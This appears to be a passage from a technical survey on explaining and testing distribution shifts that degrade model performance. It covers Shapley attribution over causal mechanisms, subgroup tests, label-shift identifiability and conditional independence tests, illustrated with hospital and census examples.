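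In another census experiment, Cai and colleagues compared an employment model's accuracy on people aged up to 25 and people aged 18 and over. Accuracy fell from the younger group to the shared distribution, which consists roughly of people aged 18 to 25, then rose again from there to the older group. People under 18 rarely have jobs, but some people between 18 and 25 are still in school and others aren't, so their employment may be hard for any model to predict.

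Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out within a single relation term, as in the example where errors among the sick and healthy cancelled. Feng and colleagues therefore decompose the drop further, by individual variable, and Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for the subgroups where performance has fallen most.

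## Which variables, mechanisms or groups account for the drop?

Patient records may contain dozens of inputs, and a large changed-relation term doesn't show which of them are involved. A hospital could do more if it knew that one laboratory test had changed, or that the extra errors were concentrated in one group of patients. Finer methods divide the drop among causal mechanisms, individual variables or groups.

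### Swapping one mechanism at a time

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The variables with arrows into X₁ are the *parents* of X₁. Given the graph, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

P(X₁,…,Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) treat each factor as a mechanism that can change without the others. To explain why the distribution of one variable changed, they replace the source mechanisms with the target ones in turn and record each effect. As with the two-way split, the effect depends on which mechanisms they have already replaced. They therefore use the *Shapley value*, a game-theory rule for dividing a jointly earned payoff among players. Each mechanism's share is its average effect over all possible orders.

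*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a model's average loss and derives formulas for a simple case with two mechanisms. To illustrate, suppose a model predicts a patient's hospital stay from a severity score, at one day per point. In the source, scores average 3 with a variance of 1, and patients stay one day per point, apart from random variation. In the target, scores average 5 and each point corresponds to two days.

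| Severity scores | Days per point | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0 |
| Target | Source | 0 |
| Source | Target | 10 |
| Target | Target | 26 |

If the scores change first, they add nothing to the drop and the relation adds 26. If the relation changes first, it adds 10 and the scores add 16. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 8 for the scores and 18 for the relation. Having sicker patients does not lower performance by itself, because the source model is right at every score, but it makes the errors larger once the relation has changed.

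The shares add up to the total increase, and a mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero. But the shares don't measure how much the error would fall if a team undid one change. Restoring the old relation would remove all 26 points of error, and restoring the old scores would remove 16.

A measure of how far the distribution moved would give a different answer. Budhathoki and colleagues also split the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two joint distributions into one term per mechanism, which requires no averaging over orders. Those terms are the same for every model and can't be negative, so they can't show that a shift was harmless or helpful to a particular model.

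Ten mechanisms, each either old or new, give 1,024 combinations, and the data come from only two of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate the loss under the others by reweighting source cases. Each weight is the product of one ratio per swapped mechanism. Each ratio comes from two domain classifiers, one using the variable and its parents and the other using only the parents.

In the outbreak example, sick patients with the symptom became 0.40/0.16 = 2.5 times as common, and patients with the symptom became 0.50/0.32 ≈ 1.56 times as common. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.6, the factor by which P(Y|X) rose for these patients, from 50% to 80%. The method fails if a variable takes a value in the target that it never takes in the source when its parents have the same values.

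### What a wrong graph does

Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the graph and has measured every variable in it. The outbreak shows why the graph matters. The Shapley values for the 0.097 rise in mean squared error depend on which way the arrow points:

| Assumed graph | Share of the first mechanism | Share of the second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Disease → symptom (correct) | P(Y): 0.097 | P(X∣Y): 0 |
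| Symptom → disease (wrong) | P(X): 0.024 | P(Y∣X): 0.073 |

Like the decomposition by X, the wrong graph wrongly suggests that the disease itself changed. Both rows add up to the same total, so the error can't be detected from the total. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of spreading when they reversed an arrow in simulations. They suggest that such results may still be meaningful, though less concise than those from the true graph. Data alone generally can't determine the direction of an arrow, so the graph has to come partly from people who know the field.

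If a hospital starts admitting older patients, blood pressure, kidney function and medication will all change as a consequence. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes this as a shift that spreads through stable mechanisms from a variable with no parents in the causal graph. Without a graph, an analyst might look at each variable's distribution separately, but a method that treats each change as a separate cause will attribute part of the drop to each variable.

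In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the US Midwest, then applied it to four in the South. They had only 250 target patients. They removed some older patients from the source data because earlier work had found little loss of performance between these regions. The mean squared error rose by 0.0366, and their method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding more older patients to the training data improved target performance by 10.8%, which was better than retraining on the 250 target patients, with or without the source data.

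The age result is partly a check that the method can find a shift the researchers created. The other shares are harder to verify because their true values are unknown. In a second study, on tissue slides from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to a change in P(X). That result assumes a graph in which the image causes the label, because pathologists assign labels by looking at the images.

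Later work applies the approach to other systems. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends it to models that outline structures in medical images, with demographics, images and annotations as the variables. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* treats the whole patient population as one mechanism and each data preparation step as its own mechanism, to distinguish a software fault from a change in the patients.

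### Two chances to get each estimate right

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their weights were somewhat noisy. An analyst can also use regression to estimate the loss under an unobserved combination. For the outbreak with new inputs and the old relation, the analyst estimates each symptom group's error rate from source data, then averages these rates over the target's mix of patients. Weighting and regression both give 27.9% if every estimate is correct.

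Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine regression and weighting by adding the weighted average of the regression's errors on source cases to the regression estimate. Suppose the regression ignores the symptom and gives every patient an error rate of 20%. With correct weights, the added term is 0.5 × (50% − 20%) + 0.5 × (5.9% − 20%) ≈ 7.9 points, which brings the estimate back to 27.9%. If the regression is correct and the weights are wrong, the added term averages zero and the estimate is still right.

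When there are several variables, each has its own regression and weights, and the result is correct as long as either the regression or the weights are correct for each variable. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues developed the method for outcomes such as average sales, but an analyst can use the model's loss on each case as the outcome. They prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can compute confidence intervals for the Shapley values.

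The method needs only an ordering of the variables in which causes come before their effects, not the full causal graph. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor differs between the two samples and influences both the inputs and the outcome. This is a strong assumption for hospital records, where income or diet could easily be such a factor. The method's robustness to a poorly fitted regression doesn't prevent the errors that an unmeasured factor can cause.

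### Ranking variables without a full graph

Feng and colleagues' method needs less causal knowledge. According to *ShapShift* (2026), it requires only dividing the inputs into two blocks, baseline variables such as age and later ones such as diagnoses. After the initial split described earlier, it ranks the later variables by how well they explain the changes in inputs and in outcomes.

Without a graph, it isn't obvious what it would mean for only some variables to shift. Feng and colleagues define two kinds of *partial shift* in a chosen set of variables:

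- In a *partial input shift*, the chosen variables take their target distribution given the baseline variables. The others keep their old distribution given the chosen ones. This supposes that the chosen variables come earlier in the causal order.
- In a *partial outcome shift*, a patient's new risk depends on the baseline variables, the chosen variables and the patient's old risk. The other variables matter only through the old risk. Simply dropping them would change P(Y|X) even if nothing had shifted.

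These partial shifts are hypotheses, so the method scores how well each one fits. For a partial input shift, it compares the predicted and actual changes in performance at each value of the baseline variables. For a partial outcome shift, it compares them at each combination of values of all the inputs. To compute the score, it divides the mean squared gap between the predicted and actual changes by the mean squared actual change, then subtracts the result from one.

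Suppose accuracy fell by 10 points among older people and 2 points among younger people, and the two groups are equally large. A partial shift that gives falls of 8 and 2 points scores 1 − 4/104 ≈ 0.96. One that gives a fall of 6 points in both groups matches the average but scores only 1 − 32/104 ≈ 0.69. The method then uses Shapley values to measure each variable's contribution to the score.

In one simulation, only the first of two related variables shifted directly, which caused the second to change too. Feng and colleagues' method ranked the first higher, while three simpler methods ranked the second higher. In another simulation, the coefficients relating several variables to the outcome changed. The largest change, from 2 to 0.8, affected accuracy less than another variable's change from 0.4 to −0.4.

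Feng and colleagues examined a hospital readmission model that was right for 70% of patients in general but only 53% of those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs between the two groups. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average, so listing those differences would hardly have narrowed the search. Their method singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. Even with 3,750 records from each group, the confidence intervals were too wide to show which diagnosis mattered more.

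### Locating and describing a change in the inputs

A team that has no target outcomes yet can still test which inputs changed. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) considers a network of sensors in which an attacker controls a few. The attacker can replay yesterday's readings from one sensor so that its own distribution looks normal, but the replayed readings no longer fit those of the neighbouring sensors. Kulinski and colleagues therefore test whether the distribution of each variable, given all the others, has changed.

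To save computation, they fit a density model to each batch and compare the slopes of the two log densities along each variable. One pass through the model gives the slopes for all variables. A version that compared nearest neighbours instead of using a density model was slow and performed relatively poorly.

This test can detect changes that separate tests miss, but it can't always trace them to one variable. In the earlier example where fever and cough went from independent to always occurring together, the distribution of each symptom given the other changed, so the test would flag both. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) instead locates changed variables by repeatedly training a domain classifier and looking at which inputs the classifier relies on most.

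*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) describes how variables changed, rather than only listing them, by using a simple rule, or map, that moves source cases until they resemble target cases. The simplest map adds the difference in averages to every case. A *k-sparse* map changes only k variables, and a *k-cluster* map divides the cases into k groups and moves each group by its own amount. The analyst increases k until the map brings the two distributions close enough without becoming too complicated to interpret.

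On US census data from 1994, the average map from men to women lowered the chance of earning more than $50,000 by about 20%. A map with four clusters showed the largest gap among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, whose chance fell from nearly 100% to 38%. Many maps can connect the same two distributions, and Kulinski and Inouye choose one that moves cases as little as possible. They warn against interpreting the map as causal. A map also doesn't show whether the change harmed the model.

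### Testing for groups that lost the most

Average accuracy can hide serious failures in particular groups. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point drop could consist of a large drop in one group and small gains elsewhere. Their method, SHIFT, looks for such groups in two stages. The analyst first chooses a minimum group size and a tolerance, so that the method ignores tiny groups and trivial losses.

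The first stage tests whether changed inputs have lowered performance by more than the tolerance in any large enough group, and runs the same test for a changed relation. It splits the data, as with a learned kernel, using one part to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test that group.

If the first stage finds a problem, the second tests possible explanations, which are partial shifts like those of Feng and colleagues. For each one, the null hypothesis is that it accounts for the loss, within the tolerance, in every large enough group. SHIFT flags a variable when it *can't* reject this hypothesis. In large samples, it misses a correct explanation at most 5% of the time at the usual significance level. But with a small sample, the test may lack the power to rule out several wrong variables, so the flagged variables are a shortlist to investigate.

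In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, Singh and colleagues changed how the outcome depended on the inputs in only one group. SHIFT's first stage detected the change in 56% of trials, compared with 6% for MMD and 26% for another kernel test. When they changed the inputs instead, the first stage detected the change in 94% of trials, MMD in 46% and the other kernel test in 0%. The comparison favours SHIFT somewhat, because the other tests are designed to detect any difference, not specifically those related to the model's errors.

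Singh and colleagues also transferred a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The number of emergency visits was SHIFT's top explanation for both changed inputs and a changed relation. The researchers found that the two hospitals' data extractions defined this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, the loss from changed inputs was no longer significant.

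### Finding the region where the relation changed

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, use a simpler method to find where P(Y|X) changed most:

1. Train a domain classifier and use it to weight the source and target cases so that both represent the shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. Train one model to predict the outcome from the weighted source cases and another from the weighted target cases.
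3. For each case, calculate the absolute difference between the two models' predictions.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to predict this difference. Report the branches where it exceeds a chosen threshold.

Liu and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico, mostly because the relation between the model's inputs and income was different there. The tree selected college-educated people who worked full time in fields such as management, business, law and education. When they used neural networks instead of boosted decision trees in step 2, the tree again selected college graduates who worked full time, but no longer by occupation.

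For five types of model, they then added 250 labelled cases to the training data, either from all of Puerto Rico or from the region. The cases from the region improved accuracy more. Liu and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the comparison doesn't count the labelled target cases that step 2 needs. They had a target sample of 4,000 for their analysis, and a team with only a few hundred labels might not find the right region.

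Liu and colleagues also used the region to identify a missing variable. They reasoned that these occupations depend on communication and that most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census data. The loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so it explained the difference between two particular places but didn't make the model more robust in general.

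### What the methods need and why they can disagree

| Method | Target outcomes? | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Full causal graph with every variable measured | Share of each mechanism |
| Quintas-Martinez and colleagues | Yes | Causal order, no hidden common influence | Share of each mechanism, with intervals |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Division into baseline and later variables | Ranking of later variables, with intervals |
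| Kulinski and colleagues | No | Several related variables | Variables that no longer fit the others |
| Kulinski and Inouye | No | A meaningful distance between cases | Simple map from source to target |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Minimum group size and tolerance | Affected group and possible explanations |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Inputs common to both populations | Region where the relation changed most |

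Two of these methods gave different explanations for nearly the same problem. Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues each trained a neural network on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. In the first study, accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, and income was the most important variable for the changed relation. In the second, accuracy fell by 13.7%, and SHIFT pointed to demographics.

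The definitions may account for much of this difference. Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which every partial outcome shift in their method can already depend on, so demographics couldn't appear in their ranking. Singh and colleagues tested demographics as one of five broad categories. The two studies also used different samples, so the results don't show which explanation is better.

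One way to test an explanation is to update the model based on it and see whether performance improves. Singh and colleagues updated their insurance model only for the affected group and only with demographic variables. This raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining on everything raised it to 0.730. The 95% intervals for the two updates overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. Feng and colleagues found that updates based on their top-ranked variables matched or outperformed those based on a competing method's choices.

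Methods that look for groups can select different ones even with perfect data, because a changed relation doesn't always cause more errors. In the outbreak, the risk of disease rose by 30 points for patients with the symptom and by 14 for those without it. With a threshold of 0.2, the region-finding algorithm would return the patients with the symptom, even though the error rate of diagnosing from the symptom fell from 50% to 20% for them. SHIFT would instead select the patients without the symptom, whose error rate rose by 14 points. A team should label cases from the first group if it wants to relearn the relation, but start with the second if it wants to prevent new misdiagnoses.

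## Can the kind of shift be identified, and what data does that take?

The kind of shift determines whether a hospital needs to relearn a relation or only reweight its old records, so the hospital would like to identify it before paying for hundreds of new diagnoses. The target inputs alone may not be enough, since label shift and covariate shift explain the rise in the symptom from 32% to 50% of patients equally well. More detailed inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, but never covariate shift.

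### Ruling out label shift without labels

Label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, so the target inputs must be a mixture of the source's class distributions:

Q(x) = Σ_y Q(Y = y) × P(x | Y = y)

Suppose the hospital records the symptom as absent, mild or severe instead of just present or absent:

| Patients | Absent | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, source | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Healthy, source | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
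| All, source (20% sick) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All, target A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All, target B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Mild symptoms are equally common among the sick and the healthy, so 30% of patients have them at any prevalence. Target A is consistent with a label shift to a prevalence of 50%. No label shift can produce target B, where 40% of patients have mild symptoms. If the source shares are known precisely, a batch of 1,000 patients from target B is enough to rule out a label shift beyond reasonable doubt, because the standard error of the mild share is only 1.4 percentage points. With 100 patients, the standard error is 4.6 points and the evidence is much weaker.

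Methods that estimate prevalence by assuming label shift still return a number for target B. The share of severe cases implies a prevalence of 20%, but the share without symptoms implies 40%, so the assumption is false. An analyst who looked at only one share would miss this. Checking the conditions that Lipton and colleagues set for black-box shift detection would not expose the problem either, because a model that diagnoses the disease from severe symptoms meets them here.

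Covariate shift can't fail in this way. Multiplying any target distribution over inputs that also occur in the source by the source's P(Y|X) gives a valid joint distribution with the same input distribution and an unchanged P(Y|X). In the source, the risks for absent, mild and severe symptoms are 4%, 20% and 60%, so covariate shift can explain both targets, with a prevalence of about 22% in target B and about 28% in target A.

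Label shift is easier to rule out when the inputs are more detailed. When the hospital recorded only whether the symptom was present, label shift could produce any share of patients with the symptom between 20% and 80%, so only a share outside that range would have ruled it out. With three input values and two classes, the distributions that label shift can produce form a line inside the triangle of all possible distributions, and most changes would move the distribution off that line. Ruling out label shift doesn't show what happened instead, and Target B could be a covariate shift or several changes at once.

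### Identifying shifts in medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues apply this kind of check to X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Their method needs no target diagnoses:

1. Test for a shift in the diagnostic model's outputs and in image features from a self-supervised network. Stop if neither test finds one.
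2. Estimate the target prevalence from the model's outputs, assuming label shift.
3. Resample the source images to match that prevalence.
4. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the shift to prevalence.
5. If they still differ, return to the outputs. If these differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixture of prevalence shift and covariate shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

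The researchers created shifts by changing the prevalence, the balance of men and women, the mix of scanners or the mix of datasets in the target. With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of the pure prevalence shifts, and with 1,000 images it identified 95%. It also identified 89% of changes in scanner or dataset with 500 images (250 examinations for mammograms). Mixtures were harder, and the results varied between datasets:

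| Mixed shift, with about 1,000 target images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA), sex and prevalence | 97% |
| Chest X-rays (PadChest), sex and prevalence | 75% |
| Chest X-rays (PadChest), scanner and prevalence | 77% |
| Mammograms, scanner and prevalence | 79% |
| Retinal photographs, dataset and prevalence | 100% |

Tests on the outputs alone detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the ratio of men to women on chest X-rays, while tests on the features alone detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. Step 1 therefore needs both kinds of test.

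These accuracies assume that the true shift is one of the types the method can report, which don't include conditional shift. For example, if radiologists changed only their definition of pneumonia, the method would report no shift. If features still differ after step 4, that is evidence against pure label shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues also infer covariate shift, which unlabelled images can't confirm. Step 4 also concludes that a shift is purely in prevalence if it finds no significant remaining difference, so it can misclassify a mixture when the batch is small.

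### Assumptions that allow both to change

An analyst who thinks inputs and outcomes have changed together can choose an assumption that allows this, as long as it leaves enough fixed to identify the shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes one called *sparse joint shift*. It allows the outcome and a few inputs to change together in any way, but assumes that the distribution of the other inputs, given the outcome and those few, stays the same.

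Suppose the disease spreads mainly among the young, and the symptom still appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy at every age. The share of patients with the symptom rises from 26% to 44% among the young and stays at 50% among the old. Within each age group this is a label shift, so the hospital can work out that prevalence rose from 10% to 40% among the young and stayed at 50% among the old. Across all patients it is not a label shift, because the sick are now younger than before.

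The calculation is simple because the analyst knows that age is the variable that matters. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies a narrower model of this kind, in which the analyst names the variable that the change in disease risk depends on. If the analyst doesn't know which inputs changed, another set of inputs might explain the same data equally well. Chen and colleagues prove that the target distribution is unique if, for every possible set, the inputs outside both that set and the true one still distinguish the classes. This means that the classes' distributions over those remaining inputs must be *linearly independent*, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. When one input shifts, the theorem therefore applies only if there are at least three inputs, one for the true explanation, one for a rival and one to tell them apart.

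Chen and colleagues' estimator, SEES, searches for weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. Each weight depends on the outcome and a limited number of inputs. The analyst applies the weights to the model's errors on source cases to estimate its target performance, and checks which inputs the weights depend on. One version handles discrete inputs. Another handles continuous inputs and replaces the strict limit on the number of inputs with a penalty, which makes the search faster. On datasets with natural shifts, Chen and colleagues report that SEES reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. An analyst without target labels can't tell whether a new dataset resembles that best case.

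*Factorizable joint shift* allows every input to change. It assumes that the ratio of target to source probability is a product of two functions, one of the inputs and one of the outcome:

Q(x,y) / P(x,y) = h(x) × g(y)

Covariate shift is the special case where g is constant, and label shift is the special case where h is constant. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends earlier results to outcomes of any type, including continuous ones, and shows that every factorizable shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

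This makes the assumption plausible, since a hospital might well see an outbreak and a change in who comes for treatment at the same time. But the assumption is too weak to determine the answer from target inputs, as Tasche had noted earlier for outcomes with a fixed set of classes. In the symptom example, suppose a label shift raises prevalence to 20%, 35%, 50% or 65%, and a covariate shift then brings the share with the symptom to 50%. The final prevalence is 28%, 40%, 50% or 60% respectively, although the inputs are the same in all four cases.

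With one symptom and one disease, a factorizable shift preserves the odds ratio, so the odds of disease are still 16 times as high for patients with the symptom as for those without it. If a separate survey showed that 40% of the hospital's patients were ill, that one extra number would leave only one possible joint distribution of symptom and disease. A small sample of diagnoses could also refute the assumption that the shift is factorizable. In the allergy season, for example, the odds ratio would fall to about 5.

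Restricting h also narrows the possibilities. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the distribution of inputs within every class change by the same factor h(x), which must come from a chosen family of functions. If the family contains only the constant 1, the assumption reduces to label shift.

| Assumption | Can target inputs contradict it? | Do they determine the target's P(Y∣X)? |
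|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Not on inputs that occur in the source | Yes, on those inputs |
| Label shift | Yes, if the inputs are detailed enough | Yes, if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent |
| Sparse joint shift | Yes, if the other inputs are detailed enough | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Factorizable joint shift | Not on inputs that occur in the source | No |

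### Testing for a changed relation with target labels

Target labels make it possible to test whether P(Y|X) has changed. Let Z record which dataset a patient comes from. P(Y|X) is unchanged if Y and Z are *conditionally independent* given X, meaning that patients with the same inputs have the same probability of disease whichever dataset they come from.

With one yes-or-no symptom, testing whether the risk given that symptom has changed takes little data. Suppose the source risk for patients with the symptom is known to be 50%, and the target risk is 80%. A binomial test at the 5% level would detect the change about 80% of the time with 20 target patients who have the symptom and whose diagnoses are known. The analyst then repeats the test for patients without the symptom and corrects for having run two tests.

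Continuous inputs, such as temperature or blood pressure, are harder because no two patients have exactly the same value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution with conditional independence, it also detects conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases would work as well. The result covers comparisons of P(Y|X) between two datasets, but assumes that the number of records from each is random. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves the same limit for fixed numbers.

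As an artificial example, suppose that among patients with a temperature of about 39°C, half are sick in the source and 80% in the target. The relation between temperature and sickness, P(Y|X), may have changed, but the difference could also come from a change in P(X) alone. This would happen if, in both datasets, patients were sick exactly when the ninth decimal place of their temperature was odd, and odd digits were more common in the target. The analyst could check the ninth decimal place, but the pattern might be in the tenth, or follow a more complicated rule. A test that must avoid false alarms for all such patterns can never detect a change in P(Y|X).

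A permutation test can't solve this, because P(X) may differ between the batches under the null hypothesis, and shuffling records between them would remove that difference. A valid test can lack power even when the changed relation is not close to an unchanged one. Shah and Peters show that some distributions without conditional independence are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every bounded, continuous distribution that has it, and that no valid test has power against them.

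### Assumptions that make a test possible

A useful test has to rule out patterns like the ninth decimal place, for instance by assuming that risk varies smoothly with temperature. Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on two regressions:

1. Pool the datasets and predict the outcome Y from the inputs X.
2. Predict the dataset Z from X.
3. For each patient, multiply the two prediction errors.
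4. Average the products and compare the average with its standard error.

If the relation is unchanged, the average should be close to zero. In the outbreak, with equal batches, it would be about 0.05, because target patients are sick more often than the pooled model predicts. The test requires the product of the regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages, to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Each error can therefore shrink much more slowly than 1/n, which many standard regression methods can achieve when the relation is smooth.

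This average can also be zero when the relation has changed. If two equally large groups of patients swap risks, as in the earlier example, the products are negative on average in one group and positive in the other, and the two averages cancel.

Lee and colleagues describe two ways to build a test. The first converts any test of conditional independence into a comparison of two datasets by discarding a small random number of records, so that the batch sizes behave as if they were random. The second weights one dataset so that its inputs match those of the other, then runs an ordinary two-sample test on inputs and outcomes together. In the outbreak, weighting would make 25% of source patients both sick and symptomatic, compared with 40% in the target. The second method depends on accurate weights, and both methods require the two datasets to cover the same inputs.

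*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) uses a simpler version of the weighting test. It uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the model's error scores on weighted source cases with those on a small labelled target sample. A significant difference means that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the weights are wrong. A non-significant difference doesn't rule out either problem, since a score that records only the size of an error can't show that overestimates have become underestimates. If the target sample is much smaller than the source sample, its size largely determines the test's power. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) notes that testing remains difficult with many inputs.

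### Measuring the change in each component

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure all the components on one scale. Their method, DetectShift, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which splits exactly in two ways:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

Each term is zero if and only if that component hasn't changed. For the three explanations of the rise in the symptom, the terms are:

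| Account | X,Y | X | Y∣X | Y | X∣Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 0.223 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| Allergy season | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.104 |

Only the columns that require target labels distinguish between the explanations of the shift. DetectShift uses domain classifiers to estimate the divergences for X, for Y, and for X and Y jointly. It then subtracts the divergence for X from the joint divergence to get the one for Y given X, and subtracts the divergence for Y to get the one for X given Y.

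For the p-values, DetectShift compares each estimate with what it would be if the component hadn't changed:

- For X, Y or both together, it shuffles records between the datasets.
- For X|Y, it shuffles records only among cases with the same outcome.
- For Y|X, it replaces each target outcome with a random draw from an estimated model of P(Y|X).

The first two procedures keep the false-alarm rate at the stated level. The third can exceed it by an amount that depends on how wrong the estimated model is, as expected from Shah and Peters' result. Even when target labels are available, label shift is easier to test than covariate shift, because the analyst can group patients exactly by whether they have the disease but not by the value of a continuous input.

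In simulations, DetectShift had about as much power as specialized tests for changes in X or Y, and considerably more for changes in X|Y or Y|X. Maia Polo and colleagues also created label shift in two image datasets and a set of product reviews by changing only the class frequencies. DetectShift correctly found changes in every component except X|Y, while the competing tests missed the change in Y|X.

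In another experiment, they mixed handwritten digits from a second collection, USPS, into MNIST. They detected a change in X but no clear change in Y|X, and reweighting the training images improved a simple classifier. However, with only about 300 test images per dataset, they could have missed a small change in Y|X. In Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, the early shift was mostly in X. From February 2020, the pandemic period, changes in Y and Y|X made up a larger share of the total. The researchers speculate that longer payment periods and lower interest rates for borrowers caused this.

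### Two classifiers that predict the dataset

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a similar subtraction. The *mutual information* I(Z;X) measures how much the inputs help to predict which dataset a record comes from. The total splits into what the inputs contribute and what the outcome adds once the inputs are known:

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

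The analyst trains one classifier to predict the dataset label Z from X and another to predict it from X and Y, using equal numbers of records from each dataset. The difference between their average log losses on held-out data estimates I(Z;Y|X). In the outbreak example, the best possible classifiers would have losses of 0.676 and 0.642, so the estimate would be 0.034. Under pure covariate shift, the two losses would be equal and the estimate would be zero, however much the inputs had changed.

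The estimate can be too high if the first classifier is imperfect, and too low if the second one is. Oda proves that each error is at most the amount by which that classifier's loss exceeds the best possible loss. An analyst worried about false alarms should therefore concentrate on the first classifier. In an example designed to make the method fail, a first classifier that was too simple produced an estimate of 0.024 even though the relation hadn't changed.

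Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, most of them built to contain known shifts. The two-classifier method and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity both separated conditional from covariate shifts perfectly (AUROC 1.0). The other eight measures had AUROCs between 0 and 0.90. MMD's was 0 because it compares only inputs, so it gave covariate shifts higher values than conditional ones.

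The two-classifier method's advantage over nearest neighbours appeared as the number of inputs grew, in tests with 6,000 records per dataset and only two informative inputs. The nearest-neighbour estimate was perfect with up to 32 inputs, fell to 0.72 with 64 and was no better than guessing with 256 or more. The two-classifier method stayed at 1.0 with up to 128 inputs when it used random forests, and with 256 when it used another type of classifier. The comparison didn't include DetectShift, so it doesn't show which way of subtracting classifier-based estimates works better.

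The method was less successful at detecting real changes in labelling. In a set of photographs labelled by many people, it detected deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels, but couldn't detect differences between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones.

With equal batches, the two terms of the split add up to at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so I(Z;Y|X) must be small when the inputs alone almost identify the dataset. A small value is then inconclusive, and Oda recommends postponing the decision instead of declaring the relation unchanged.

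### Inputs that occur in only one population

In the extreme case, the source contains only adults and the target only children. I(Z;Y|X) is then zero even if the relation between X and Y changed, because age identifies the dataset. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, trace the problem to the definition of conditional probability. P(Y|X) is defined only for inputs that can occur under P. The source risk for a five-year-old could be 1% or 99% without changing the source distribution, so the average change in risk over the target children has no definite value.

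DISDE deals with this by comparing relations only on the shared distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, instead compare nearby cases. They use *optimal transport*, which matches source inputs to target inputs so that the matched inputs are as close as possible overall. An added penalty spreads each source input over several target inputs and makes the solution unique. They then compare the outcome distributions of each matched pair and average the differences. The result is well defined even if the two populations have no inputs in common.

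However, it no longer measures a change in P(Y|X) at the same input. Suppose a disease's risk depends on age in the same way in both populations, rising by one percentage point per year. If source patients are spread evenly between 20 and 30 and target patients between 10 and 20, the optimal matching pairs patients who are ten years apart on average. The measured change would be ten points, although a single relation between age and risk fits all the data. With the added penalty, the measure can be positive even when the two populations are identical, because the matching pairs some patients with others of a different age.

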